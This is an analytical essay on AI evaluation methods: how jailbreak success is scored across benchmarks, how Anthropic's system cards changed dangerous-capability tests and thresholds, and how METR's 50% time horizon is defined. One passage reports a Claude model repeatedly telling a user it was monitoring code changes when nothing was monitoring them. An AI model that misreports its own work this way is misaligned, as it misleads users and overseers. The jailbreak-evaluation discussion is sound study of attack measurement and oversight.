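Replacing phrase matching with a small language model can produce the opposite error. Bin Safi had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the answers as compliance, but it still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them because most were plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Researchers like small judges because, like phrase matching, they are free to run and don't change over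 time.

Bin Safi's results also partly support the old rule. The share of answers that the eight judge models did not label as refusals varied much less in relative terms, from 38.4% to 61.4%. Judges agree more on whether a model refused than on whether it helped, so a paper about refusals alone could defend a refusal-based metric. But readers would be wrong to take that number as the share of dangerous answers.

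### Three attempts at a common standard

In 2024, three groups released benchmarks intended to fix these problems. Mazeika and colleagues had found nine different evaluation setups in ten earlier papers on automated testing.

| | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 313 | 510, of which 110 include images | 100 |
| Link to AdvBench | Source of 10% | One model for the 200 standard requests | Source of 18% |
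| Main judge | Language model with detailed scoring instructions | Specially trained classifier | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt |
| Result for each answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Yes or no | Yes or no |

All three removed duplicates and replaced phrase matching. HarmBench also fixed the length of answers at 512 tokens (pieces of words) and kept the requests used to develop methods separate from those used in the final test. It used this setup to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

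JailbreakBench is the refusal benchmark most closely related to RobustBench, the image-classifier leaderboard that made 8/255 a standard. The two projects share some authors, and JailbreakBench's website is built from RobustBench's code. JailbreakBench also stores the prompts and answers behind each result, so researchers can switch to a better judge and apply it to the old answers without running the old jailbreaks again.

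The three repairs did not produce a common standard. JailbreakBench stops answers at 150 tokens by default, less than a third of HarmBench's limit. StrongREJECT's average score measures something different from a share of yes verdicts. A jailbreak could therefore have three properly measured results that readers can't compare. Each group had good reasons for its choices. Chao and colleagues, for instance, picked Llama 3 70B over the similarly accurate GPT-4 because anyone can download it and its owner can't change it later.

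### Did researchers switch?

Some tests have inherited arbitrary choices. Within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, several teams, including the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5, had used its requests, judge or stored prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* dropped phrase matching after it made frequent errors in pilot runs, and found that HarmBench's classifier agreed best with its human labels. HarmBench's 512-token limit is also becoming a convention, but Huang and colleagues justified adopting it with evidence that rates settle by that length.

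Other papers kept the old rule. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 prominent jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that phrase matching was still the predominant method. Many of those studies may predate the 2024 repairs, so the review does not show how many authors ignored the repairs. The 30-phrase paper from May 2026 is clearer evidence that the old rule persisted. It also reports results from a language-model judge throughout, so readers can check whether its conclusions depend on the rule. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers changed judges after 2024, and the earlier study of benchmark adoption measured citations, not scoring methods.

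Phrase matching nevertheless meets most of the tests for lock-in. Researchers have had better judges since 2024, and cost is rarely a good reason not to use them. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests for less than a dollar. The larger obstacles are probably that old baselines can't be rescored without stored answers, and that a stricter judge usually makes a new jailbreak look less impressive. The same incentive kept weak baselines in use in search research.

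New standards can also exaggerate how wrong the old ones were. Huang and colleagues contrast earlier claims of over 90% success with a best result of about 30% on their benchmark. But their benchmark lists the details a harmful answer would need, about four per request, and reports the average share of them that the answers contain. If every answer contained 30% of the details, the result would be 30%, although a yes-or-no judge might count every answer as a success. Part of the drop therefore comes from the change in scoring.

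### Too many tests, or too few ways of scoring them?

Several researchers think safety testing has the opposite problem, with too many tests and too little agreement. Solanke catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, put only seven in the "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited tests, and concluded that the main failure is fragmentation rather than scarcity. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about 13 sets of requests for malicious code. The sets ranged from 100 to 12,662 requests, and their refusal rates measured different things. None came with a standard statistic for how well raters agreed on the refusal labels.

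Another 2026 review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues), found much more uniformity among the 210 safety benchmarks it examined. For 79% of them, the main or only result was a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, and 81% tested only risks that their makers had defined in advance. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

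The two reviews are compatible because they look at different parts of the evaluation protocol. Solanke mainly shows that the tests and the details of their metrics vary, while Yu and colleagues show that the form of the result rarely does. Researchers probably also have more incentive to create new sets of requests than new scoring rules. A new set of requests is publishable and can be scored with an existing rule without changing any code, whereas a new scoring rule needs checking against human judgement and its results are hard to compare with earlier ones. New judges do appear, but most are still used to calculate a proportion from yes-or-no verdicts. Of the six that Mu tested, four return a yes or no, and Mu applied cut-offs to the other two.

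Solanke found that benchmarks use "attack success rate" and closely related names for quite different calculations. Some count every success, some count similar successes only once, and others grade severity or measure how much a defence helps. Solanke did not count how often each metric name has conflicting definitions, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

The inherited 8/255 limit at least made defences comparable, because *RobustBench* also fixed the attacks and the scoring. Jailbreak researchers have often reused a list of requests or a scoring rule but chosen their own answer lengths, numbers of attempts and cut-offs. Their tests therefore have the faults of the inherited convention, with little of the comparability that would normally justify keeping it.

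## Do dangerous-capability evaluations carry over old tests and thresholds?

Some dangerous-capability evaluations carry over old tests and thresholds, but at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the thresholds have changed more easily than the theory of lock-in would suggest. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the company reused many tests from one model to the next and usually dropped a test soon after its models passed it. It also moved or removed several thresholds as the models approached them.

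A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with a severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards suit this question because they give a threshold for most tests, and often a reason for using the test. Five of them show how the tests changed over the year:

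- May 2025: Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4
- September 2025: Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5
- November 2025: Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5
- February 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6
- May 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8

They cover one company, so they can't show whether other developers behave in the same way.

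### What a low score can rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. In 2025 the policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A lower checkpoint was for a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

No test measures either ability directly, so Anthropic used easier tasks that any model with the ability should manage. A model that failed them could then be judged to lack the ability, which the company calls ruling out a threshold. A pass shows much less, because a model may do well on the easier tasks and still be unable to do the whole job.

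Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability passes the test. If a share *h* of harmless models also pass, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *h*)

A pass raises the chance from 10% to 36% when *h* is 20%, but only to 10.5% when *h* is 95%. A saturated test like this can't reassure anyone or give much cause for alarm, which is a good reason to stop using it.

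### Four tests over a year

| Test | Origin | Threshold | Opus 4, May 2025 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | 42 of the benchmark's 500 software repairs, later 45 | More than 50% solved, averaged over 10 runs | 39.5% | Reached 47.2% in February 2026; gone by May |
| Data deduplication | A public task from METR, a group that evaluates AI agents | F1 of at least 80% in at least 20% of trials | 32.6% of trials | Gone by September 2025 |
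| LAB-Bench subset | Four parts of a multiple-choice biology benchmark from FutureHouse | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three | Gone by February 2026 |
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking contests | None | 22 of 39 solved | Called saturated in February 2026; gone by May |

Anthropic had better reasons for some of these thresholds than for others. For SWE-bench, it took the 50% from its policy, under which a model had to reliably complete "a majority" of tasks lasting two to eight hours. The match is loose, since the subset consists of repairs estimated to take people more than one hour. LAB-Bench's makers had published human scores, which gave an obvious reference point. For the deduplication task, in which a model writes a program to remove near-identical lines from a file, Anthropic explained why it chose the task but not why it chose 80% or 20%.

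Cybench had no threshold because the policy set none for cyberattacks. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that it was highly uncertain whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

Anthropic declared the deduplication task "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation" as soon as Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% threshold. Sonnet 4's result was weak evidence that its true success rate exceeded 20%, because a model with a rate of exactly 20% would do at least as well about one time in five. But wrongly counting it as a pass would be a cautious error, since it would lead Anthropic to stop relying on the test for reassurance.

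Anthropic dropped LAB-Bench before any of these models had fully met its threshold. Opus 4.5 scored above the human level on questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but not on those about scientific figures, even though Anthropic now let it crop the images to look more closely. Under a literal reading of the rule, the model had still not reached the threshold. In the next card, Anthropic omitted biology tests that had saturated and were no longer informative, presumably including LAB-Bench. It moved the figure questions to the card's section on general abilities.

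When Anthropic dropped Cybench, it added two tests, ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, that give models less guidance. It also kept a test from an earlier card in which models have to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. This test separates Anthropic's models much better than Cybench did. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of trials and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in 70.8%, while both would probably have scored close to 100% on Cybench.

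### The test that stayed too long

The hard subset of SWE-bench comes closest to lock-in. Scores stayed below 50%, rising from 39.5% for Opus 4 to 43.8% for Opus 4.1, 45.3% for Sonnet 4.5, 46.7% for Opus 4.5 and 47.2% for Opus 4.6.

Yet in September 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models were "arguably at this point", meaning the checkpoint that the test was supposed to show they had not reached. It had already put the matching security measures in place. From then on the test had no effect on the decision it was designed to inform, but the company still ran it with the same threshold for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reported that both were below it.

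The scores may have levelled off because of the test rather than the models. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the score on the hard subset rose by 2 points, while the Cybench score rose from 60% to 93%. OpenAI's audit, described earlier, found flaws in at least 16% of all SWE-bench Verified problems. If the same share of the 45 hard tasks were impossible to pass, about 38 valid tasks would remain, and the threshold of half would be 19. Sonnet 4.5 solved 20.4 on average, so it would already have crossed that threshold.

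Anyone relying on this test alone would therefore have been falsely reassured for months. Anthropic used other evidence too, so the harm was probably small. The 50% threshold had little to do with why Anthropic dropped the test. By May 2026 it had stopped reporting the whole group of automated research and engineering tasks, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

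### Is there a reliable trend?

The main argument for repeating a test is that it shows how quickly models are improving, even if nobody can justify the threshold. A developer has an advantage over academic researchers here because it can rerun its own older models instead of copying scores from other papers. But the trend is reliable only if the protocol stays the same, and it often changed in these cards.

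When the hard subset grew from 42 to 45 tasks, Anthropic reported the older models' scores on the original 42. Opus 4.1 had solved 18.4 of those, so its score on all 45 would have been between 40.9% (if it failed the three added tasks) and 47.6% (if it solved them). Sonnet 4.5's 45.3% falls in that range, so the published scores don't show which model was better at these tasks.

Anthropic made a less obvious change to how it reports Cybench scores. In May 2025 it described its cyber results as successes within 30 attempts, and Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 puzzles, or 56%. Later system cards give the average success rate of a single attempt, which was 93% for Opus 4.6. Comparing 56% with 93% would understate the improvement, because Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle when it had 30 attempts. Anthropic also reduced the number of puzzles from 39 to 37 because it had trouble running some of them.

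In some cases the published result for the same model differs from one card to the next:

| Result | Model | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best speed-up of a piece of low-level code | Opus 4 | 72.7× | 48.9× |
| Cybench, single attempt | Opus 4.5 | 82% | 79% |
| Score of virus protocols written with the model's help | Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Anthropic doesn't explain these differences. New runs could account for the first two, and the smaller set of puzzles could also have affected the Cybench result. For the virus protocols, the company had said that it was asking more virologists for feedback, so the graders may have revised their marks. The models usually rank in the same order with either figure. For example, Sonnet 4.5's best speed-up of 108.6× is higher than both results for Opus 4. So the cards are good evidence of large improvements but poor evidence of small ones.

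Some of the text is also left over from earlier cards. The September 2025 threshold for SWE-bench still refers to "these 42 problems", although the test had 45 by then. In both May and November 2025, the company reported the "first successful solve" of an unassisted network attack by a Claude model, in almost the same words. The February 2026 card describes 15 web puzzles and 22 cryptography puzzles, as the May 2025 card did, but gives results out of 13 and 18. None of these slips would change a decision about a model, but they show that a description can pass from card to card without anyone checking it against the current test, as happens when papers copy a methods section.

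### Old cut-offs under a new name

Two biology cut-offs have outlasted the decisions they once informed. One comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, written by the research organisation SecureBio. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treated any model that matched this score as over the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Several large developers share the test through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so the 22.1% threshold could become a convention well beyond Anthropic.

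The other cut-off applies to two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus. A score below 50% ruled out the lower of the company's two levels of biological risk, a score above 80% indicated it, and scores in between required more tests. Outside partners helped develop the tasks, but the cards give no reason for choosing 50% or 80%.

In May 2026 Anthropic still used the 22.1% and 80% thresholds, now as "benchmarks of notable capability". It no longer uses them to decide which safeguards a model gets, because it applies the protections for this level to its leading public models by default. It chose to work on tests of more advanced biological abilities instead of improving the existing tests.

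That seems sensible, but even an unimportant test can cause confusion. A third test in the same group, which still uses its old protocol, asks a model to design DNA that evades the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, whereas the generally stronger Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic says this was mainly because the automatic grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took.

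### From scores to a staff survey

The change from fixed scores to judgement is clearest for automated AI research. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for one set of tasks, which were scaled-down versions of its own research. A lower score would rule out AI R&D-4, and a higher one "would require closer scrutiny". Sonnet 4.5 scored below the threshold, at 0.514, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored just above it, at 0.604 and 0.612.

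After Opus 4.5 passed, Anthropic looked more closely, roughly as it had said it would, partly by asking staff what they thought. It argued that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that an expert can, while still failing at work that takes weeks and requires cooperation with colleagues. Tests of such work are hard to build because someone has to design tasks that last for weeks and then judge the results.

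In February 2026 Anthropic went further and wrote that its decision on Opus 4.6 "rests primarily" on a survey of 16 staff, and the survey had also changed.

| | May 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 7 | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Question | Can it fully automate a junior researcher? | Same | Same | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? |
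| Threshold set in advance | Fewer than half say yes, and the median boost to productivity is below 3× | Same | Same | None |
| Yes answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 at first, 0 after follow-up |

In February, 11 of the 16 thought such a replacement was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of these five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, so the company contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The final result was 0 of 16.

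Checking contradictory answers is reasonable, but the company does not report contacting any of the 11 people who had given the convenient answer, some of whom might also have misread the question. Following up only with people who said yes can reduce the number of yes answers but can't increase it.

The revision probably didn't decide the outcome. Five out of 16 is 31%, and the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, or 2×. Even the original answers would have ruled out AI R&D-4 under the threshold from the earlier surveys. But nobody outside the company could tell in advance what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic says the survey was meant to inform the executive who makes the decision, and that it expected many yes answers for a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous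 model".

Anthropic did not run a new survey for Opus 4.8. It reasoned that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold, and that everyday use had shown it was far from replacing researchers. It also published five examples of the model's failures from about 5,600 work sessions. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring some code changes when nothing was monitoring them. The examples show the kind of mistake staff had in mind, but not how often it happens, because staff chose them as failures. Anthropic acknowledges that they also don't settle whether a model with these weaknesses could still speed up research dramatically.

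### Thresholds that moved

A threshold can lose its force when a judgement replaces a score, or when the threshold itself changes. Thresholds changed in several places between 2025 and 2026.

The most precise case is a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. By November 2025, Anthropic had set two warning signs in advance: a score more than twice the internet group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 (25%). Opus 4.5 came close to both, with 1.97 times the internet group's score and an average of 5.8 failures. In the next system card, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8 (10%) after consulting experts and gave no threshold for the score.

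The new limit makes it harder for a model to trigger the warning, but there is a sound argument for it, because the company had already said that a single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol. If the 18 possible failures were independent, fewer than 1% of protocols would avoid them all at a 25% failure rate, compared with about 15% at a 10% rate. The timing is harder to defend, because the change came straight after a near miss. The change did not affect the outcome for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, too many to trigger even the old warning. They had three days for the task, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the apparent decline in performance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not be real.

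Anthropic made a larger change to its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 the threshold was still the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models could cross it in the near future. By May a revised scaling policy, as Anthropic quotes it, required either that models be able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that AI progress accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. A model that could do every junior job but no senior one would have crossed the old threshold, but would cross the new one only if it also caused that acceleration.

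Replacing the threshold just before a model might cross it affected safeguards less than the timing suggests. Once a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. In November 2025 it had promised to write such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to make close calls about the threshold. The change left these protections in place but removed a prediction that outsiders could have checked.

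Version 3.3 of the policy also reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier decisions would be the same under either wording. The two wordings could still give different results for a model that greatly speeds up the work of existing experts without replacing them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure about Opus 4.8 on this point.

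Sometimes the scoring changed after the results were in. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview at predicting how well sequences would work. Anthropic then added a second score covering only the top 5% of sequences, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on it. The reason for adding it is plausible, since a designer would make only the best candidates. Anthropic also kept the original score in the card and applied its existing benchmarks to it. Still, the second score deserves less weight than if Anthropic had chosen it before seeing the awkward result.

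### Comparing each model with the last

A threshold can also drift without anyone rewriting it. SecureBio's creative biology test asks about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a rough proxy for the ability to invent new biological weapons. The test never had a firm cut-off. In May 2025, Anthropic treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a model was safe. By September, Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with "previous Claude models", so the reference point could rise with every release.

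Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41. Later models scored 0.45 (Opus 4), 0.48 (Sonnet 4.5), 0.52 (Opus 4.5) and 0.60 (Opus 4.6). No increase was larger than 0.08, but together they raised the score by nearly half. The company warned of this "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the moment when a model crosses an important line, and therefore gave the test little weight.

The argument for releasing Opus 4.8 is safer because it compares the model with a stronger one, Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is below a threshold and Opus 4.8 is weaker in every relevant way, Opus 4.8 is below the threshold too. But any mistake in the judgement about Mythos Preview carries over to every model the company compares with it.

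### Lock-in or loose thresholds?

In these cards, thresholds that move too easily seem to be a greater danger than tests that are kept too long. Three of the four tests disappeared soon after they stopped being informative, and the fourth stayed mainly because little depended on it. The difficulty of rerunning a dozen baselines barely applies here, because Anthropic chooses its own tests, can rerun its own models, and doesn't need anyone else to agree to a switch.

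The same freedom makes thresholds weak. The company that sets them also runs the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. Most of the changes came when models were close to a threshold or already past it, which is when a fixed threshold would have been most useful to outsiders. Each change had a stated reason, and none clearly reversed the decision on the model in question. But a series of reasonable adjustments could add up to a much weaker standard, just as the small steps on the biology test added up to a large step.

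Sticking to old thresholds would also have caused problems. On one of the two virus tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Opus 4.5 0.85, Opus 4.6 0.79 and Opus 4.8 0.77. A rule based solely on a cut-off of 0.80 on that task would have required less protection for the two newest models than for the two older ones.

Judgement can also lead to more caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. A rule that required these safeguards only after a model had clearly passed a dangerous-capability test would not yet have applied. But a judgement like this is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

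## Is the 50% time horizon becoming an inherited threshold?

Some researchers now use METR's 50% time horizon without giving a new reason for choosing 50%. The threshold isn't locked in, because METR is still revising the method and publishes the data needed to calculate time horizons at other percentages. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, recently enough that its spread can be traced.

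### From task times to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They then ran each AI model on each task about eight times and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

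For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

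H(*p*) = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

### Why 50%?

Kwa and colleagues borrow their method from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, and look for the difficulty at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. Ord writes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly.

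Horizons at high success rates are much harder to measure. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each approximate length. If even 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to complete, no model could exceed 98% success, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

These are good statistical reasons, but they have nothing to do with how reliable an agent needs to be. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

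METR also reports an 80% time horizon because Kwa and colleagues wanted to check whether choosing 50% had affected the long-run trend. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207. Kwa later called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet at other percentages

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's revised horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the slope, β, which is about 1.37 because (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 20/55. The 90% horizon is then 55 × (1/9)^(1/1.37), or about 11 minutes.

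That last figure depends on the shape of the curve. Ord proposed a different curve, in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The table compares the two curves when both give a 50% success rate at 55 minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 min | 55 min |
| 80% | 20 min | 18 min |
| 90% | 11 min | 8 min |
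| 99% | 1.9 min | 0.8 min |

Ord gives this model's original horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon has since fallen by only 7%, while the 80% horizon has risen by a third. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty term that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, which probably explains most of the change.

### Does the percentage change the trend?

Taking logarithms of the formula for 80% gives

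log H(0.8) = log *h* − (log 4)/β

If every model has the same β, the last term is a constant, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon by the same factor, and both double at the same rate. With a factor of five and a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. This delay matters if a developer requires a safeguard once a model's horizon reaches a fixed length.

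If slopes differ, the growth rates can differ too. Suppose the leading 50% horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes in a year, doubling every six months, and the earlier model has a slope of 1.

| Later model's slope | 80% horizon, earlier model | 80% horizon, later model | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | 60 min | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 15 min | 42 min | 8 months |
| 1.25 | 15 min | 79 min | 5 months |

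The two trends would keep diverging only if slopes kept changing in the same direction.

So far, the slopes of real models seem too similar, or too hard to estimate, for this to matter much. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. But if the slopes barely differ, METR's original check is less impressive, because the formula nearly guarantees that 50% and 80% horizons will double at similar rates.

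The 50% and 80% horizons also depend on each other because both come from the same fitted curve. Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the better results on short tasks made the curve steeper.

### Half the tasks, or half the time?

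A model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length falls somewhere between always solving half of them and solving each of them half the time. METR's web page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

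In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss separates two ways to define a time horizon. One uses the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and the other uses the average rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose one-hour tasks are split equally into easy, typical and hard, and a model succeeds on 99%, 80% and 17% of them respectively. Its average is 65%, well below its 80% rate on typical tasks. For a weaker model with rates of 95%, 50% and 5%, the average is 50%, the same as its rate on typical tasks. The two definitions therefore agree at 50%, but Moss estimates that their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about ten. METR doesn't seem to have chosen 50% for this reason, but it is a good argument for keeping it.

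In November 2026, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* used METR's records of individual attempts to examine another common reading of the curve. Some analysts had inferred from the fall in success on longer tasks how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Zhao proved that the curve alone can't show this. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the risk could be rising, falling or constant, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

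Repeated attempts at the same task help separate these explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on an artificial task with two open models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Conclusions about what happens inside METR's tasks therefore remain conditional on this assumption, although the horizon is still a valid summary of final results.

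### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) relaxed this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

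Their two new models of the data predicted unseen results better than a shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original error bars. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly identical.

The flat stretch complicates comparisons between the 50% and 80% horizons. In the simpler of the two models, if ability rises steadily, the 80% horizon follows the same path as the 50% horizon but later. Both rise quickly through the flat stretch, but at different times, so their growth rates can differ temporarily even when all slopes are equal.

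Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and their results, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading. For their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured human time properly, and both assumptions are open to challenge.

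### Choices that matter more

Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% shortens every model's horizon by a broadly similar factor, but changing the tasks can affect one model much more than another. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the current tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of long research tasks on which it had done very well.

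The small number of long tasks has also drawn criticism. *How to game the METR plot* argues that 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that developers could train for them because their topics are public. When METR released a larger task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, whereas changing the success threshold had moved the original estimate by only 3 days.

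The time horizon depends just as much on whose times are used as the human baseline. On a few real software problems from METR's own work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a 55-minute horizon might correspond to only a few minutes of work for someone who knows the code. The horizon also depends on the scoring rule. Giving partial credit instead of counting only full successes would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at nearly two hours.

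*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed percentage with the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This is the largest effect of any change to the threshold, but the result depends on how often the testers failed. METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early, so Kwa and colleagues consider the human success rates artificially low.

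### The method on Project Euler

METR applied the method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For models with only an overall score available, METR's researchers assumed the average slope from the original study. They excluded benchmarks where human time was a poor guide to AI success. Others have also adopted the 50% definition. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page repeats it, and *BRIDGE* (2026) starts from it to predict how long people need for tasks that nobody has timed.

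The clearest case of copying is *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a June 2026 study by Holmes and Schmitt. They analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 maths problems from a website that publishes how quickly its users solve each one. They fitted logistic curves "following METR" and reported horizons at 50% and 80%, without a new argument for either number. They did reconsider other parts of the protocol, dropping METR's weighting of task families because their problems don't come in families, and testing several values for a separate 50% cut-off in their analysis of computing effort.

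The usual reason for choosing 50% is weak on this dataset. The best models solved almost 90% of attempts, and only three or four problems took people longer than those models' 50% horizons. Many more problems took people about as long as the 80% horizons. For GPT-5.4, the 90% confidence interval was 2.7 to 10.1 hours for the 50% horizon and 0.9 to 2.3 hours for the 80% horizon, which is narrower even in proportion to the estimate.

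The choice of success rate also changed the order of two closely ranked models. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer time horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (3.38 hours versus 2.57), but at 80% its horizon was slightly shorter (1.27 hours versus 1.30). The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so neither ranking is reliable.

The choice of human baseline had a much larger effect. Holmes and Schmitt used the average of the five fastest solvers, which gave GPT-5.4 a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours. Using only the fastest solver would have given 2.7 hours, and using the fastest fifty would have given 107 hours. The 107-hour figure is an extreme case, because the site counts time from a problem's publication and slower users may have started days late. Still, moving from the fastest solver to the fastest ten nearly tripled the horizon, about as much as lowering the success threshold from 80% to 50%.

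### Still under revision

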